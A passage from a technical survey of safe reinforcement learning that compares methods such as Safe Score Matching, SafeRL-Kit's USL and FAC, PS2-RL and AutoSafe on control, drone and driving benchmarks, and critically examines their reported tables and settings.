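| Following another car | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Keeping a lane | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone | 0 | 8.9 | 0 |

Starting from a grid is a demanding test because it includes feasible states that a policy might rarely visit in ordinary use. Still, SAC-Lagrangian was also free of violations on three of the four tasks, so it differed from FPI-SAC in safety only on the drone task. FPI-SAC's advantage over CPO is clearer, especially in lane keeping. On four Safety Gym tasks, FPI-SAC kept violations near zero with returns comparable to or higher than the baselines'. A version of SAC with a hand-designed barrier was also fairly safe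 but had lower returns.

### Safe Score Matching

The networks in these methods usually output one action or a bell-shaped distribution around one. This is a problem when the safe actions are in separate groups, such as when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side but can't go straight ahead. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, September 2026) addresses this with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action over several small steps. Such a policy can choose either route from almost the same state.

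Their method, SSM, has no multiplier. It classifies a state as feasible if the safety critic estimates a worst value of zero or less for at least one of the actions checked. SSM cannot check every action, so it normally checks eight: one that the policy proposes and seven random variations on it. In feasible states, training moves actions towards higher return, provided the critic rates them as safe. In infeasible states, it moves them towards a lower worst value.

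Li and colleagues compared SSM with RAC, RESPO and other methods on two drone tasks and a simulated F-16 that had to settle at low altitude. SSM had the lowest tracking error on one drone task, the lowest final error on the other, and the highest success rate with the F-16. On the second drone task, SSM needed one million training steps, RAC four million and RESPO six million.

They also trained the methods on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with speed limits. The table gives average return and the number of steps over the speed limit in a 1,000-step episode, across five seeds. CAL and ALGD are average-cost methods, and both had a cost limit of 25. CAL uses a conventional policy and ALGD uses a diffusion policy.

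| Method | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: unsafe steps | Swimmer: return | Swimmer: unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |

SSM was the safest method on both tasks. On HalfCheetah it also had a higher return than every other method except RAC, whose policies often exceeded the speed limit. RESPO had ten million training steps and the others had one million; after one million, RESPO's return on HalfCheetah was only 447. The SSM version in the table differs from the one in the drone and F-16 tests. It trains the diffusion policy towards a different target, and on HalfCheetah it replaces every positive h with 0.5, which discards the size of the violation.

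A further navigation test suggests that the diffusion policy may contribute more to this improvement than reachability. SAC-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero had a return of 29.0 and a cost of 5.67. A diffusion policy trained with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier and the same limit had a return of 36.3 and a cost of 1.27. SSM had almost the same return, 36.1, and a slightly lower cost, 1.00, but about 6.5% of its episodes still contained a violation.

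### From exact tables to trained networks

The proofs for Feasible Policy Iteration rely on a table, where improving one entry leaves the others unchanged. With a network that estimates F, as with a multiplier network, correcting one state can worsen another, so the region can shrink. Yang and colleagues argue that the logarithmic penalty preserves steady expansion because it keeps every intermediate solution feasible. That requires an accurate estimate of F and updates that never overshoot the boundary, and a trained network guarantees neither. In their plots, the learned regions grew steadily and approached the largest feasible regions, but only on control tasks with few state variables.

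Convergence proofs for multipliers provide no more protection in practice. Li and colleagues found that in two of RAC's five HalfCheetah runs, the multiplier fell to about zero and the policy then broke the speed limit at almost every step. An exact multiplier would have risen again as the violations continued. Li and colleagues used their own version of the code and a third of the training steps that the original settings were designed for, so their result may overstate how often RAC fails.

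The search for the safest action is another source of error. With a fixed critic, checking only a few actions is cautious, because the safest of a few can't be safer than the safest of all. During training, though, the critic learns from targets that use the same limited search, and its errors can make the result too optimistic or too pessimistic. When SSM checked eight actions during training, it violated the constraint in 2.2% of 500 test episodes on the second drone task. When it checked 32, there were no violations, but the final tracking error rose from 0.32 to 0.45.

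Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error is known never to exceed ε, requiring an estimated value of −ε or less excludes every infeasible state. Under the same bound, with a cut-off of zero, the only infeasible states that can pass are those whose true value is between 0 and ε. Their experiments use a cut-off of zero, and they acknowledge that it is hard to know when such a bound holds.

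### A boundary in the wrong place

For the car at 20 m/s, let h be minus its distance from the obstacle in metres. The lowest achievable safety value is then 40 minus the distance, so the car must begin full braking at 40 m. If the critic's estimates are 2 too low, the estimated boundary is at 38 m, and a car that begins full braking there hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. Requiring an estimated value of −2 or less would prevent this crash, but with an accurate critic it would make the car brake 2 m earlier than necessary.

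A region that is too small can reduce return much more than this. In the altitude task, Yu and colleagues trained one version of SAC with a barrier condition based on h and its rate of change. The learned map marked the entire permitted band as unsafe whenever the drone moved up or down at a speed of 1. If the units are metres and seconds, a drone rising at that speed could cut its thrust and gravity alone would stop it within about 5 cm. The resulting policy never broke the altitude limits, but it moved only horizontally and tracked the circle badly.

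The safety index, another hand-designed condition, gave the wrong region even at zero vertical speed. The drone flew above the upper limit and then moved horizontally inside the band, so it was neither safe nor good at the task.

Li and colleagues measure such errors by comparing each method's predictions with what happens when its policy runs. The false-safe rate is the share of predicted-safe states from which the policy later breaks the constraint. Coverage is the share of all tested states that the method predicts are safe. A method can lower its false-safe rate by predicting that fewer states are safe, so the two measures need to be read together. On the first drone task, SSM had the lowest coverage, but RESPO still had a lower false-safe rate than SSM.

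These measures test whether a method correctly identifies the states its own policy can keep safe. They do not show how much of the largest feasible region those states cover, because a state from which the policy crashes counts as unsafe even if a better policy would have survived. Finding the largest feasible region requires a separate solution, like the numerical one Yu and colleagues used for the point on a line. Such a solution is rarely available for robots with dozens of sensor readings.

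## The SafeRL-Kit comparison on control and driving tasks

Most of the methods described so far first appeared in papers that used different tasks, baselines and base algorithms, so their published scores are hard to compare. SafeRL-Kit runs several of them in one code base. Linrui Zhang and colleagues published a first comparison at a 2022 workshop on autonomous driving and a larger one at the AAAI conference in 2023.

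Both papers test the safety layer, off-policy Lagrangian training with a single multiplier, FAC and Recovery RL. Recovery RL switches to a second policy when a risk critic rates the task policy's action as too dangerous. The workshop paper also tests EPO, which uses a fixed penalty. The AAAI paper instead tests USL, which combines EPO's penalty with repeated corrections of the action.

### One base algorithm, one set of settings

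Every method builds on TD3 and trains with five random seeds, and unconstrained TD3 is the baseline. The policy and the critics have a learning rate of 0.0003, the discount factor is 0.99, and the cost is binary. Zhang and colleagues kept these settings the same for all tasks, so the comparison measures how well each method works without task-specific tuning.

The AAAI paper sets a cost limit of 0.1 for every method, but not every method applies it to discounted future cost. Recovery RL applies it to the discounted probability of a violation, and the safety layer applies it only to the predicted cost of the next step.

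The AAAI paper uses six tasks:

| Task | Agent and goal | What counts as unsafe | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | A four-legged robot runs forward | Going too fast, or leaving a 4 m wide track | 500,000 |
| Stabilization | A cart keeps a pole upright | Pole angle or angular velocity above 0.2 | 100,000 |
| PathTracking | A quadrotor follows a circle | Leaving a rectangular area | 500,000 |
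| SafetyGym | A point robot moves to a goal | Entering one of eight hazards, each 0.3 m in radius | 500,000 |
| PandaPush | A robot arm pushes a cube to a target | The cube hits a second cube on the direct route | 100,000 |
| SafeDriving | A car follows markers along a road | Hitting something or leaving the road | 1,000,000 |

SafeDriving runs in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator that generates roads automatically. The agent controls the car's speed and steering, and observes the car's motion, navigation information and lidar readings of its surroundings. In the workshop paper, Zhang and colleagues doubled MetaDrive's original traffic density to make the task harder. They also included a penalty in the reward for collisions and for leaving the road, because they considered the task too hard to learn otherwise. Even unconstrained TD3 is therefore trained to avoid crashes, and the comparison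 measures what a constraint adds to that penalty.

### Scores on the six tasks

The first table gives the episode cost rate in percent. All figures are averages at the end of training.

| Task | USL | FAC | Lagrangian | Safety layer | Recovery RL | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 0.63 | 1.07 | 27.17 | 12.73 | 15.10 | 95.34 |
| Stabilization | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 6.98 | 0.10 | 12.89 |
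| PathTracking | 0.17 | 6.33 | 5.77 | 18.79 | 6.22 | 48.40 |
| SafetyGym | 1.49 | 1.84 | 2.47 | 5.17 | 4.06 | 5.41 |
| PandaPush | 0.17 | 3.48 | 6.28 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 12.56 |
| SafeDriving | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 3.81 |

The second table gives the return. Its SafeDriving figures match the success rates in the workshop paper, so they are shares of successful trips, not sums of reward. The PandaPush figures are probably success rates too, since that task's reward is never positive.

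| Task | USL | FAC | Lagrangian | Safety layer | Recovery RL | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 966 | 979 | 897 | 936 | 966 | 1,382 |
| Stabilization | 228 | 214 | 232 | 223 | 204 | 238 |
| PathTracking | 242 | 218 | 241 | 206 | 229 | 249 |
| SafetyGym | 6.4 | 9.7 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| PandaPush | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| SafeDriving | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

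USL has the lowest cost rate on every task except SafeDriving, and the safety layer usually has one of the highest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that USL keeps cost at or near zero with competitive or better returns. This fits four of the tasks reasonably well. It does not fit SafetyGym, and in SafeDriving USL's cost rate is low but not close to zero.

Only four of the 30 combinations of safety method and task have a cost rate within the steady 0.1% that the limit permits, and all four are on Stabilization.

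### Where the ranking changes

On PandaPush, Recovery RL has a cost rate of 0.66%, compared with 3.48% for FAC, and almost the same success rate. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (±0.57 and ±2.55 points), so the reversal is likely but not certain. Unlike on the other tasks, safer policies also earn much more reward than the unconstrained one. The second cube stands on the direct route, so a policy that learns to go around it is probably more likely to reach the target.

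On PathTracking, FAC, Recovery RL and the single multiplier are effectively tied on cost rate, at 5.77% to 6.33%, with confidence intervals of two to four percentage points on either side. The single multiplier achieves 10% more return than FAC.

The largest loss of return is on SafetyGym, where USL has the lowest cost rate of any method, 1.49%, but less than half of TD3's return. The single multiplier's cost rate is about one percentage point higher, at 2.47%, but it keeps 90% of TD3's return. USL's policy still has 15 times as many unsafe steps as the limit permits in the long run.

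The fixed penalty may explain some of this loss. USL multiplies excess cost by 5 on every task, regardless of reward scale. A penalty of 5 for one extra unsafe step is over a third of TD3's return for an entire episode on SafetyGym, but about 0.4% on SpeedLimit. An exact penalty that is larger than necessary does no harm if the critics are accurate. But when the cost critic wrongly rates a safe route as dangerous, a larger penalty makes the policy more likely to avoid that route.

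The single multiplier's result on SpeedLimit depends heavily on the robot. With this method, the four-legged robot exceeds the speed limit in 27% of steps. In the workshop paper's task of the same name, which used a four-wheeled race car, the single multiplier averaged 7.3 unsafe steps per episode of up to 500 steps, or about 1.5%.

### The driving results

In SafeDriving, FAC has the lowest cost rate (0.66%) and the lowest success rate (69%). Compared with the single multiplier, it cuts unsafe steps by almost two-thirds and completes five fewer trips per 100. Its lead over USL is less certain because their confidence intervals overlap for both cost and success.

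The workshop paper measures cost as the number of unsafe steps per episode. The last column below divides that number by the success rate, to check whether a method looks safe mainly because its car rarely reaches its destination.

| Method | Race car: return | Race car: unsafe steps | Driving: success rate | Driving: unsafe steps | Driving: unsafe steps per successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
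| EPO | 685 | 5.4 | 0.73 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| FAC | 632 | 7.8 | 0.68 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Lagrangian | 566 | 7.3 | 0.74 | 9.2 | 12.5 |
| Safety layer | 652 | 76.3 | 0.73 | 12.9 | 17.7 |
| Recovery RL | 624 | 187.1 | 0.78 | 14.2 | 18.2 |

FAC is still the safest method in driving after this adjustment. EPO is nearly as safe and has a higher success rate. On the race-car task, EPO has the highest return and the fewest unsafe steps. Its advantage in return there over FAC and the single multiplier is larger than the confidence intervals, but its advantage in safety is not.

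The driving results in the two papers almost certainly come from the same runs, so they should not count as separate evidence. Dividing the workshop paper's unsafe steps by 500 gives the AAAI paper's cost rates to within 0.01 percentage points for all four methods that appear in both papers, and the confidence intervals match too.

EPO's result also matches USL's. Its 4.29 unsafe steps convert to 0.86%, against 0.85% for USL, and both methods have a success rate of 0.73. Either USL's correction stage made no measurable difference in driving, or the AAAI table reuses EPO's result. Either way, the driving task provides no evidence that correcting actions improves on the penalty alone, although correction clearly helped on SpeedLimit in the separate test of USL's two stages.

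The shared divisor is also a problem because the AAAI paper defines the cost rate as unsafe steps divided by episode length, and methods with different success rates are unlikely to all average exactly 500 steps. The calculation probably used a fixed 500, yet the workshop paper gives the maximum length of a driving episode as 1,000 steps. If FAC's episodes ran to that length, its true cost rate would be 0.33%, while in episodes shorter than 500 steps it would be higher than 0.66%. The ranking of the methods by unsafe steps per episode doesn't depend on the divisor.

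The limit permits a steady cost rate of 0.1%. At face value, FAC's rate is 6.6 times that, USL's 8.5 times, the single multiplier's 18.5 times, the safety layer's 26 times and Recovery RL's 28 times. Even if the violations came in clusters, FAC's discounted future cost would average about 0.66 over the states it visited in a long episode, so its policy must have exceeded the limit of 0.1 in at least some states. Those states may have been infeasible, especially in dense traffic, but neither paper measures whether they were.

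### Violations during training

The next table gives the total cost rate, which covers all training steps, in percent:

| Task | USL | FAC | Lagrangian | Safety layer | Recovery RL | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 0.63 | 1.85 | 8.01 | 8.00 | 8.25 | 62.56 |
| Stabilization | 1.77 | 2.07 | 9.05 | 18.27 | 16.63 | 20.01 |
| PathTracking | 5.36 | 11.92 | 12.18 | 39.44 | 25.08 | 42.22 |
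| SafetyGym | 3.07 | 3.97 | 4.31 | 5.79 | 6.40 | 12.80 |
| PandaPush | 1.56 | 4.28 | 10.37 | 12.89 | 6.17 | 12.35 |
| SafeDriving | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.33 | 3.96 | 5.42 | 6.22 |

USL is the safest method during training on five tasks and ties with FAC on the sixth, SafeDriving. There, 1.30% of their steps are still unsafe, or 13,000 in a million, compared with about 54,000 for Recovery RL and 62,000 for TD3.

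This measure puts Recovery RL and the safety layer at a disadvantage. In SafeRL-Kit, both spend the first fifth of training in a warm-up, learning to predict danger but not yet acting on the predictions. On Stabilization, the warm-up lasts 20,000 steps, and Recovery RL had about 16,600 unsafe steps in all of training. Most of them could have occurred before the recovery policy took control.

On SpeedLimit, the single multiplier's final cost rate is more than three times its average over training, so the robot's speeding must have got worse late in training. The final rate also has a confidence interval of ±14 points. If the multiplier was still oscillating, as Zhang and colleagues say happens with Lagrangian methods, stopping the run somewhat earlier or later could have given a very different final rate.

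### FAC and the multiplier's learning rate

FAC's good driving result depends on a low learning rate for its multiplier. Zhang and colleagues tried several rates and found that raising the rate can make performance much worse, with large swings during training, especially in FAC. They recommend a multiplier learning rate far below the policy's, but they report the tests only as learning curves, without summary numbers.

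SafeRL-Kit tested FAC on the driving task and the single multiplier on the race car, so the difference in sensitivity to the learning rate could come from the task as well as the method. It is still plausible that FAC is more sensitive, because the changes to a network's weights add up in its output. If the last hidden layer has 256 units that each output 0.5, and the network's output passes through a softplus function where its slope is 0.5, one plain gradient step moves the multiplier about 16 times as far as it would move a single multiplier. A learning rate that is low enough for a single multiplier can therefore be too high for a network.

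SafeRL-Kit compensates by updating FAC's multiplier network only once every 12 steps. It updates the policy every second step with a learning rate 30 times higher, so the policy's learning rate summed over updates is 180 times the multiplier network's. By this rough measure, the two were about equal in the original FAC settings. The SafeRL-Kit scores therefore come from a version of FAC whose multiplier network learns much more slowly, relative to the policy, than in the version Ma and colleagues published. SafeRL-Kit's version also uses TD3 instead of SAC and a cost limit a hundred times tighter.

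FAC also starts with a larger multiplier than the single-multiplier method, which starts at zero. SafeRL-Kit passes the multiplier network's output through softplus, so a new network with outputs near zero gives every state a multiplier of about 0.7. If discounted cost averages 20 above the limit, a single multiplier that updates at every step needs about 3,500 steps to reach 0.7. At an average excess of 1, it needs about 69,000, which is most of the training on Stabilization or PandaPush. Part of FAC's safety advantage in those short tasks may therefore come from its initial penalty rather than from treating states separately. The initial penalty should matter much less over the million steps of SafeDriving.

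### Why Recovery RL does worse than in its original tests

Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced Recovery RL in 2021 and found that it balanced task success and violations better than Lagrangian baselines. In SafeRL-Kit, however, Recovery RL is less safe than the single-multiplier Lagrangian method on four of the six tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weakness mainly to errors in the risk critic, but their own changes to the method probably contributed.

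The original Recovery RL trains the risk critic on recorded violations before the agent starts its task. In SafeRL-Kit, the critic has no prior data and learns only from the violations that the agent commits. This makes the comparison more even, since the other methods have no prior data either, but it removes an important part of the method, because a recovery policy is only useful if the critic can detect danger before the agent reaches it.

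The second change concerns what happens after a violation. Recovery RL's critic learns from the target

c + (1 − c) × γ × its estimate for the next state and action,

where c is the cost of the present step. Once c is 1, the target is 1 and the future no longer matters. This makes sense if a violation ends the episode, as it does in the original method. Zhang and colleagues found that ending episodes this way kept agents from learning to drive well, so they let the episodes continue. They kept the critic's target unchanged, because it prevents the estimate from growing too large.

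As a result, the recovery policy gets little training signal for leaving an unsafe state that takes several steps to escape. Suppose a car is travelling at 2 m/s where the limit is 1.5 m/s, and full braking lowers its speed by 0.1 m/s per step. If it brakes, four more steps are unsafe, for a discounted cost of 3.9. If it keeps its speed, the discounted cost is 100. An ordinary cost critic therefore rates braking as much better. An exact risk critic gives both actions a value of 1, because the next step is unsafe in either case, so the recovery policy has no gradient to follow.

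This explanation fits the scores fairly well. Recovery RL does badly on both versions of SpeedLimit, where an agent can stay above the limit for a long time. On the race car, more than a third of its steps are unsafe if episodes run to the full 500 steps. It does well on PandaPush, where the danger is hitting a single obstacle. Rerunning SpeedLimit with a risk critic that sums future costs would test the explanation decisively, but neither paper does this, so it remains a hypothesis.

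Recovery RL stores both the action the task policy proposed and the action the agent took in its buffer. The task policy learns from its proposal and the outcome that followed, even when the recovery policy chose the action taken. It can therefore learn that a dangerous proposal leads to an intervention, and stop making it.

### What binary costs leave out

SafeRL-Kit's safety layer uses neither the continuous signal nor the pre-collected data that Dalal and colleagues used for theirs. On SafetyGym, its return and final cost rate are almost the same as TD3's, which suggests the layer seldom made a useful correction. The scores are good evidence against using a one-step linear layer with a binary cost, but they provide little evidence about a layer with a well-chosen distance signal.

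Zhang and colleagues chose binary costs because a hand-designed danger signal requires knowledge of the task and may be hard to define for complicated tasks. Binary costs are reasonable for a general comparison, but they favour methods whose critics add up costs over many steps, including the two that Zhang and colleagues propose. A driving engineer usually has distances and speeds available and could use them in the cost. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) implements the same five types of method for autonomous driving, with a cost that combines continuous interaction risk with penalties for specific events.

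### Errors in the published tables

Several entries in the AAAI paper look wrong. On PandaPush, the safety layer and the single multiplier have the same cost rate and confidence interval, 6.28 ± 4.44, although their returns and total cost rates differ. One entry is probably a copy of the other. The longer preprint with appendices repeats both entries, so comparing the two versions doesn't show which is correct. The mistake affects the order of these two methods but not Recovery RL's lead over FAC.

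On PathTracking, the cost rates in the test of USL's two stages are about half those in the main comparison, and this mismatch also appears in both versions of the paper. Dividing the same number of unsafe steps by an episode length twice as long would produce this pattern, and the fixed divisor in the driving results makes such an error plausible. By either set of figures, USL is far safer than the other methods on PathTracking.

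The reported settings are also inconsistent. The speed limit for the four-legged robot is 1.5 m/s in the main text and 0.15 m/s in the appendix. The safety layer's cost limit is 0.02 in the workshop paper and 0.1 in the AAAI appendix, but its driving results are the same in both, so at least one of these limits cannot have produced them. Anyone reproducing the comparison should check the code rather than rely on the tables of settings.

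### Familiar roads

Neither SafeRL-Kit paper states whether the test roads differed from the training roads. This matters because an agent that has memorised its training roads may drive safely on them but still crash on new ones. *Seeing Before Colliding*, which trains agents to anticipate danger from camera images, shows how easily training and test roads can overlap in MetaDrive.

The simulator picks a road by dividing a seed number by the number of scenarios and taking the remainder. With the default of 100 scenarios, seeds 42 and 1042 give the same road, so new test seeds may still produce roads used in training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that two methods both had catastrophic failures in about 40% of test episodes under this default, but differed clearly when the number of scenarios was raised to 10,000. Overlapping roads can hide differences in safety as well as make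 results look better than they are. If SafeRL-Kit's tests had the same overlap, the small gap between FAC and USL would be even less informative.

### The same methods on TRPO

Zhang and colleagues developed USL and EPO, chose their settings and adapted every competing method, so tests by other researchers matter. *GUARD* is one such test, although it builds partly on SafeRL-Kit's software. *GUARD* implements the safety layer, USL, FAC and the single-multiplier method on top of TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, and sets the target cost to zero.

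In GUARD, as in SafeRL-Kit, the safety layer performs poorly on complicated robots. It works well on a drone and a three-jointed arm, but its linear model fails on the four-legged Ant. The two benchmarks differ on how FAC compares with the single multiplier. In SafeRL-Kit, FAC has the lower cost rate on five of six tasks and the lower return on four. In GUARD, FAC generally earns more reward, at a slightly higher cost. Whether a separate multiplier for each state makes a policy more or less cautious therefore seems to depend on the base algorithm and the settings.

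USL also no longer comes out ahead in GUARD, which finds that it earns good rewards but learns only moderately safe policies. GUARD groups it with the safety layer in the least safe of three families of constrained methods, although an earlier passage in the same paper contradicts this by crediting the family with better cost reduction. However, GUARD describes USL as the correction step alone, applied after a warm-up of unconstrained training, and doesn't mention the penalty on the policy. Without that penalty, USL also did badly in Zhang and colleagues' own SpeedLimit test. GUARD's result is therefore a reason for caution about correcting an unconstrained policy, but not a test of the full method that came out ahead in SafeRL-Kit.

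## Later comparisons of safety and return

In the SafeRL-Kit comparison, no method used its robot's equations of motion, and every score was an average over five training runs. Two papers from June 2026 compare methods that don't use these equations with filters that do. One of them also reports the result of each method's worst training run, which shows that some respectable averages include models that failed every time.

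### A backup plan checked at every step

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, a barrier filter that needs no formula for the safe region. The designer first certifies a small base set of states, such as those around hovering, where a simple linear controller can keep the system forever. A backup policy then learns to reach that set. Its score is β^N if it arrives safely after N steps and zero if it breaks a constraint or never arrives, where β is a discount factor. A state is recoverable if the backup policy reaches the base set from it within a fixed time without a violation.

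When the task policy proposes an action, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how a small change in that state would shift each point on the simulated path. It uses these calculations to set a linear constraint on the action for each point, which keeps the safety margin there from shrinking faster than the barrier condition allows. The filter then picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies all the constraints. In a recoverable state, at least one such action exists because the backup policy's action satisfies them.

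The proof covers any task policy, even an untrained one. It requires exactly known, deterministic dynamics in which the action enters linearly, and a recoverable starting state. The controller must also act often enough, since the filter checks only a finite number of points. The experiments use a filter model that matches the simulator, so they do not test what happens when the model is wrong. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and real hardware to future work.

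### Ten models per method

In both tasks, part of the reference path is unsafe. The first task uses a unicycle, a simplified vehicle controlled through its acceleration and turning rate. It must stay within 1.8 m of the centre of a lane while following a path that swings out to 2.5 m. In the second task, a drone is given a vertical loop to follow, and the top of the loop is above a 3 m ceiling.

Yun and colleagues trained ten models per method and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The penalty methods are SAC with either 1 or 1,000 deducted from the reward for every unsafe step. Model predictive shielding, a recovery method, switches to a recovery policy when simulation shows that the proposed action would leave no safe way back. Tracking errors in the table are interquartile means over the ten models, and "worst" is the share of safe episodes for the least safe model.

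| Method | Uses known dynamics | Unicycle: lateral error (m) | Unicycle: safe episodes (%) | Unicycle: worst (%) | Drone: position error (m) | Drone: safe episodes (%) | Drone: worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | No | 0.53 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 47.3 | 0 |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | No | 1.11 | 100 | 100 | 1.14 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | No | 0.52 | 30.0 | 0 | 1.94 | 58.6 | 0 |
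| CPO | No | 2.51 | 64.2 | 0 | 10.62 | 70.0 | 0 |
| Barrier filter | Yes | 1.75 | 100 | 100 | 3.71 | 100 | 100 |
| Model predictive shielding | Yes | 0.68 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 1.99 | 100 | 100 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | Yes | 0.97 | 100 | 100 | 1.34 | 100 | 100 |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | Yes | 0.53 | 100 | 100 | 0.59 | 100 | 100 |

All the methods drew their starting states from the same sampler, which accepts only recoverable states. Every violation in the table was therefore avoidable.

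### What an average over models can hide

SAC-Lagrangian's unicycle models were safe in 30% of episodes on average, and the worst was never safe. The average alone does not show how much models differ, since ten models that are each safe in 30% of episodes have the same average as three that are always safe and seven that never are.

The second explanation is more likely, because the paper also gives an interquartile mean of 16.7% for these safety rates. With ten models, the usual calculation drops the two highest and two lowest scores and averages the other six. If three models scored 100% and seven scored zero, the remaining six scores would be one 100% and five zeros, which average 16.7%.

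The interquartile mean can make a method look safer than the plain mean does. In CPO's drone results, the interquartile mean is 83.3% and the plain mean is 70%. Seven perfect models and three that always hit the ceiling would produce both numbers, because trimming removes two of the three failing models.

All-or-nothing results are unsurprising in the drone task because the dynamics have no randomness and every flight starts within about 0.1 m of the same position along each axis. A model that crosses the ceiling once will probably do so every time. The 10,000 test flights per method are therefore closer to ten independent tests than to 10,000. A single CPO training run has roughly a 30% chance of producing a model that always fails, which is different from producing a model that fails on 30% of its flights.

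Perfect scores need the same caution, because if a quarter of the models trained with the large penalty were unsafe, all ten in a sample would still be safe about 6% of the time. PS2-RL's proof of safety does not depend on such sampling, as long as its assumptions hold.

The SAC-Lagrangian results do not fairly measure Lagrangian training at its best, partly because the cost limit was zero, which had caused problems in earlier experiments. Yun and colleagues also gave the baselines PS2-RL's training settings where applicable, including one gradient step per eight environment steps. On the unicycle, this allows only 125,000 updates in a million steps.

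A fixed penalty did better without any model of the dynamics, provided it was large enough. When the reference path is 2.5 m from the centre, the unicycle loses 7.6 in reward per step by staying at the lane's edge, so leaving the lane is worthwhile with a penalty of 1 but never with a penalty of 1,000. The larger penalty doubled the lateral error.

### The cost in tracking accuracy

No policy can follow the unicycle's path exactly and stay in the lane. Even a vehicle that followed the path perfectly up to the lane's edge and waited there would have a lateral error of about 0.35 m. PS2-RL's 0.53 m is fairly close to that, and almost the same as SAC-Lagrangian's 0.52 m. PS2-RL loses performance in speed tracking instead, with an error of 0.80 m/s using the learned backup policy and 0.43 m/s using the hand-designed one. Yun and colleagues consider this a good trade because the reward penalises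 squared lateral error about 19 times as heavily as squared speed error.

The barrier filter followed the path very badly. Its lateral error was 1.75 m, while a vehicle that ignored the path and drove down the middle of the lane would have an error of 1.77 m. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the barrier, which excluded too many usable states. They had computed it by sum-of-squares optimisation, a method that searches for polynomial barriers. They tried six barrier gains and two penalty weights, so a single poor setting is unlikely to explain the error.

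On the drone, the barrier condition limits only thrust, because thrust changes the vertical acceleration directly, while rotation changes it only after the drone has tilted. The filter therefore can't turn the drone away from the ceiling. The filter's formula also ignores the motors' limits, so its safety on this task is unproven, despite a perfect record in the experiments.

PS2-RL's advantage over these filters depends on how many states its backup policy can recover. On the unicycle, the learned policy recovered 33% of the tested states within one second, compared with 23% for the hand-designed policy, and lateral error fell by almost half. In a separate test with a three-second horizon, a learned policy recovered 98% of the states that a numerical reachability calculation classified as safe at 5 m/s.

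The filter has to stay on after training. When Yun and colleagues removed it from their best drone model, the drone crossed the ceiling in every episode, by 0.49 m on average at the highest point. They also added the filter to an ordinary tracking policy that had trained without it. This combination was safe in all 1,000 episodes, but the policy trained with the filter had 45% less position error. Training with the filter is slow, taking almost 13 hours on one graphics card for the drone task. Once trained, the policy and filter together take 0.62 milliseconds per decision.

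### Blending two controllers instead of switching

Model predictive shielding had occasional violations on the unicycle, apparently because it switched back and forth near the edge of the lane. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, try to avoid abrupt switches of this kind. Their method, AutoSafe, takes the action

(1 − w) × the learned policy's action + w × a safe controller's action.

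The weight w depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

w = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

AutoSafe learns the sharpness p along with the policy. At m = 0.5, the safe controller's share of the action, w, is 38% when p = 1 but only 8% when p = 5. Random exploration is proportional to 1 − w, so the agent explores less as it nears the boundary. At the boundary w is 1, and the safe controller alone determines the action.

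Blending can be dangerous when safe actions are in separate groups, as in the earlier example of passing an obstacle on the left or the right. But the safe controller in these experiments is linear and pulls the system back towards a central state, so a partial correction usually helps.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four simulated tasks, using five seeds each. The table gives the mean return, with the mean number of violations in brackets, for AutoSafe and four of the other methods. Action replacement uses the same type of safe controller as AutoSafe but switches to it at a threshold. Barrier projection is an ordinary barrier filter.

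| Method | Uses known dynamics | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 479 (74) | −155 (24) | 0.6 (2,437) | 602 (1,896) |
| Lagrangian | No | 475 (99) | −193 (24) | 0.0 (262,756) | 18 (17,825) |
| Action replacement | Yes | 385 (0) | −124 (0) | 17.5 (50) | 1,881 (0.2) |
| Barrier projection | Yes | 448 (44) | −143 (13) | 132 (877) | 13 (17,502) |
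| AutoSafe | Yes | 478 (0) | −131 (0) | 741 (0) | 2,015 (0) |

AutoSafe had no violations on any task and led by a wide margin in return on the drone. On the other tasks, its advantage over action replacement was smaller or absent. Action replacement earned a higher return on glucose control, and on the four-legged robot the difference of 134 was well within the standard deviations of 462 and 758.

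The Lagrangian method had over 100 times as many violations as unconstrained SAC on the drone and earned no reward. A constraint should not have that effect in a working implementation, so the result reflects failed training more than the method's potential.

Barrier projection violated the constraints on all four tasks. The barrier filter in Yun and colleagues' experiments never violated its constraints, but it was too restrictive to do the task. A valid barrier with an accurate model and enough control authority should prevent violations, so barrier projection must have lacked at least one of these. Because the two baselines failed in opposite ways, neither result can be taken as representative of barrier filters in general.

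### When the safe controller wants something else

Cao and colleagues also examined why switching can harm learning. In a cart-pole task, the safe controller always returned the cart to the centre, while the learned policy had to hold it at a target 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the centre. The further the target was from the centre, the more the two controllers conflicted.

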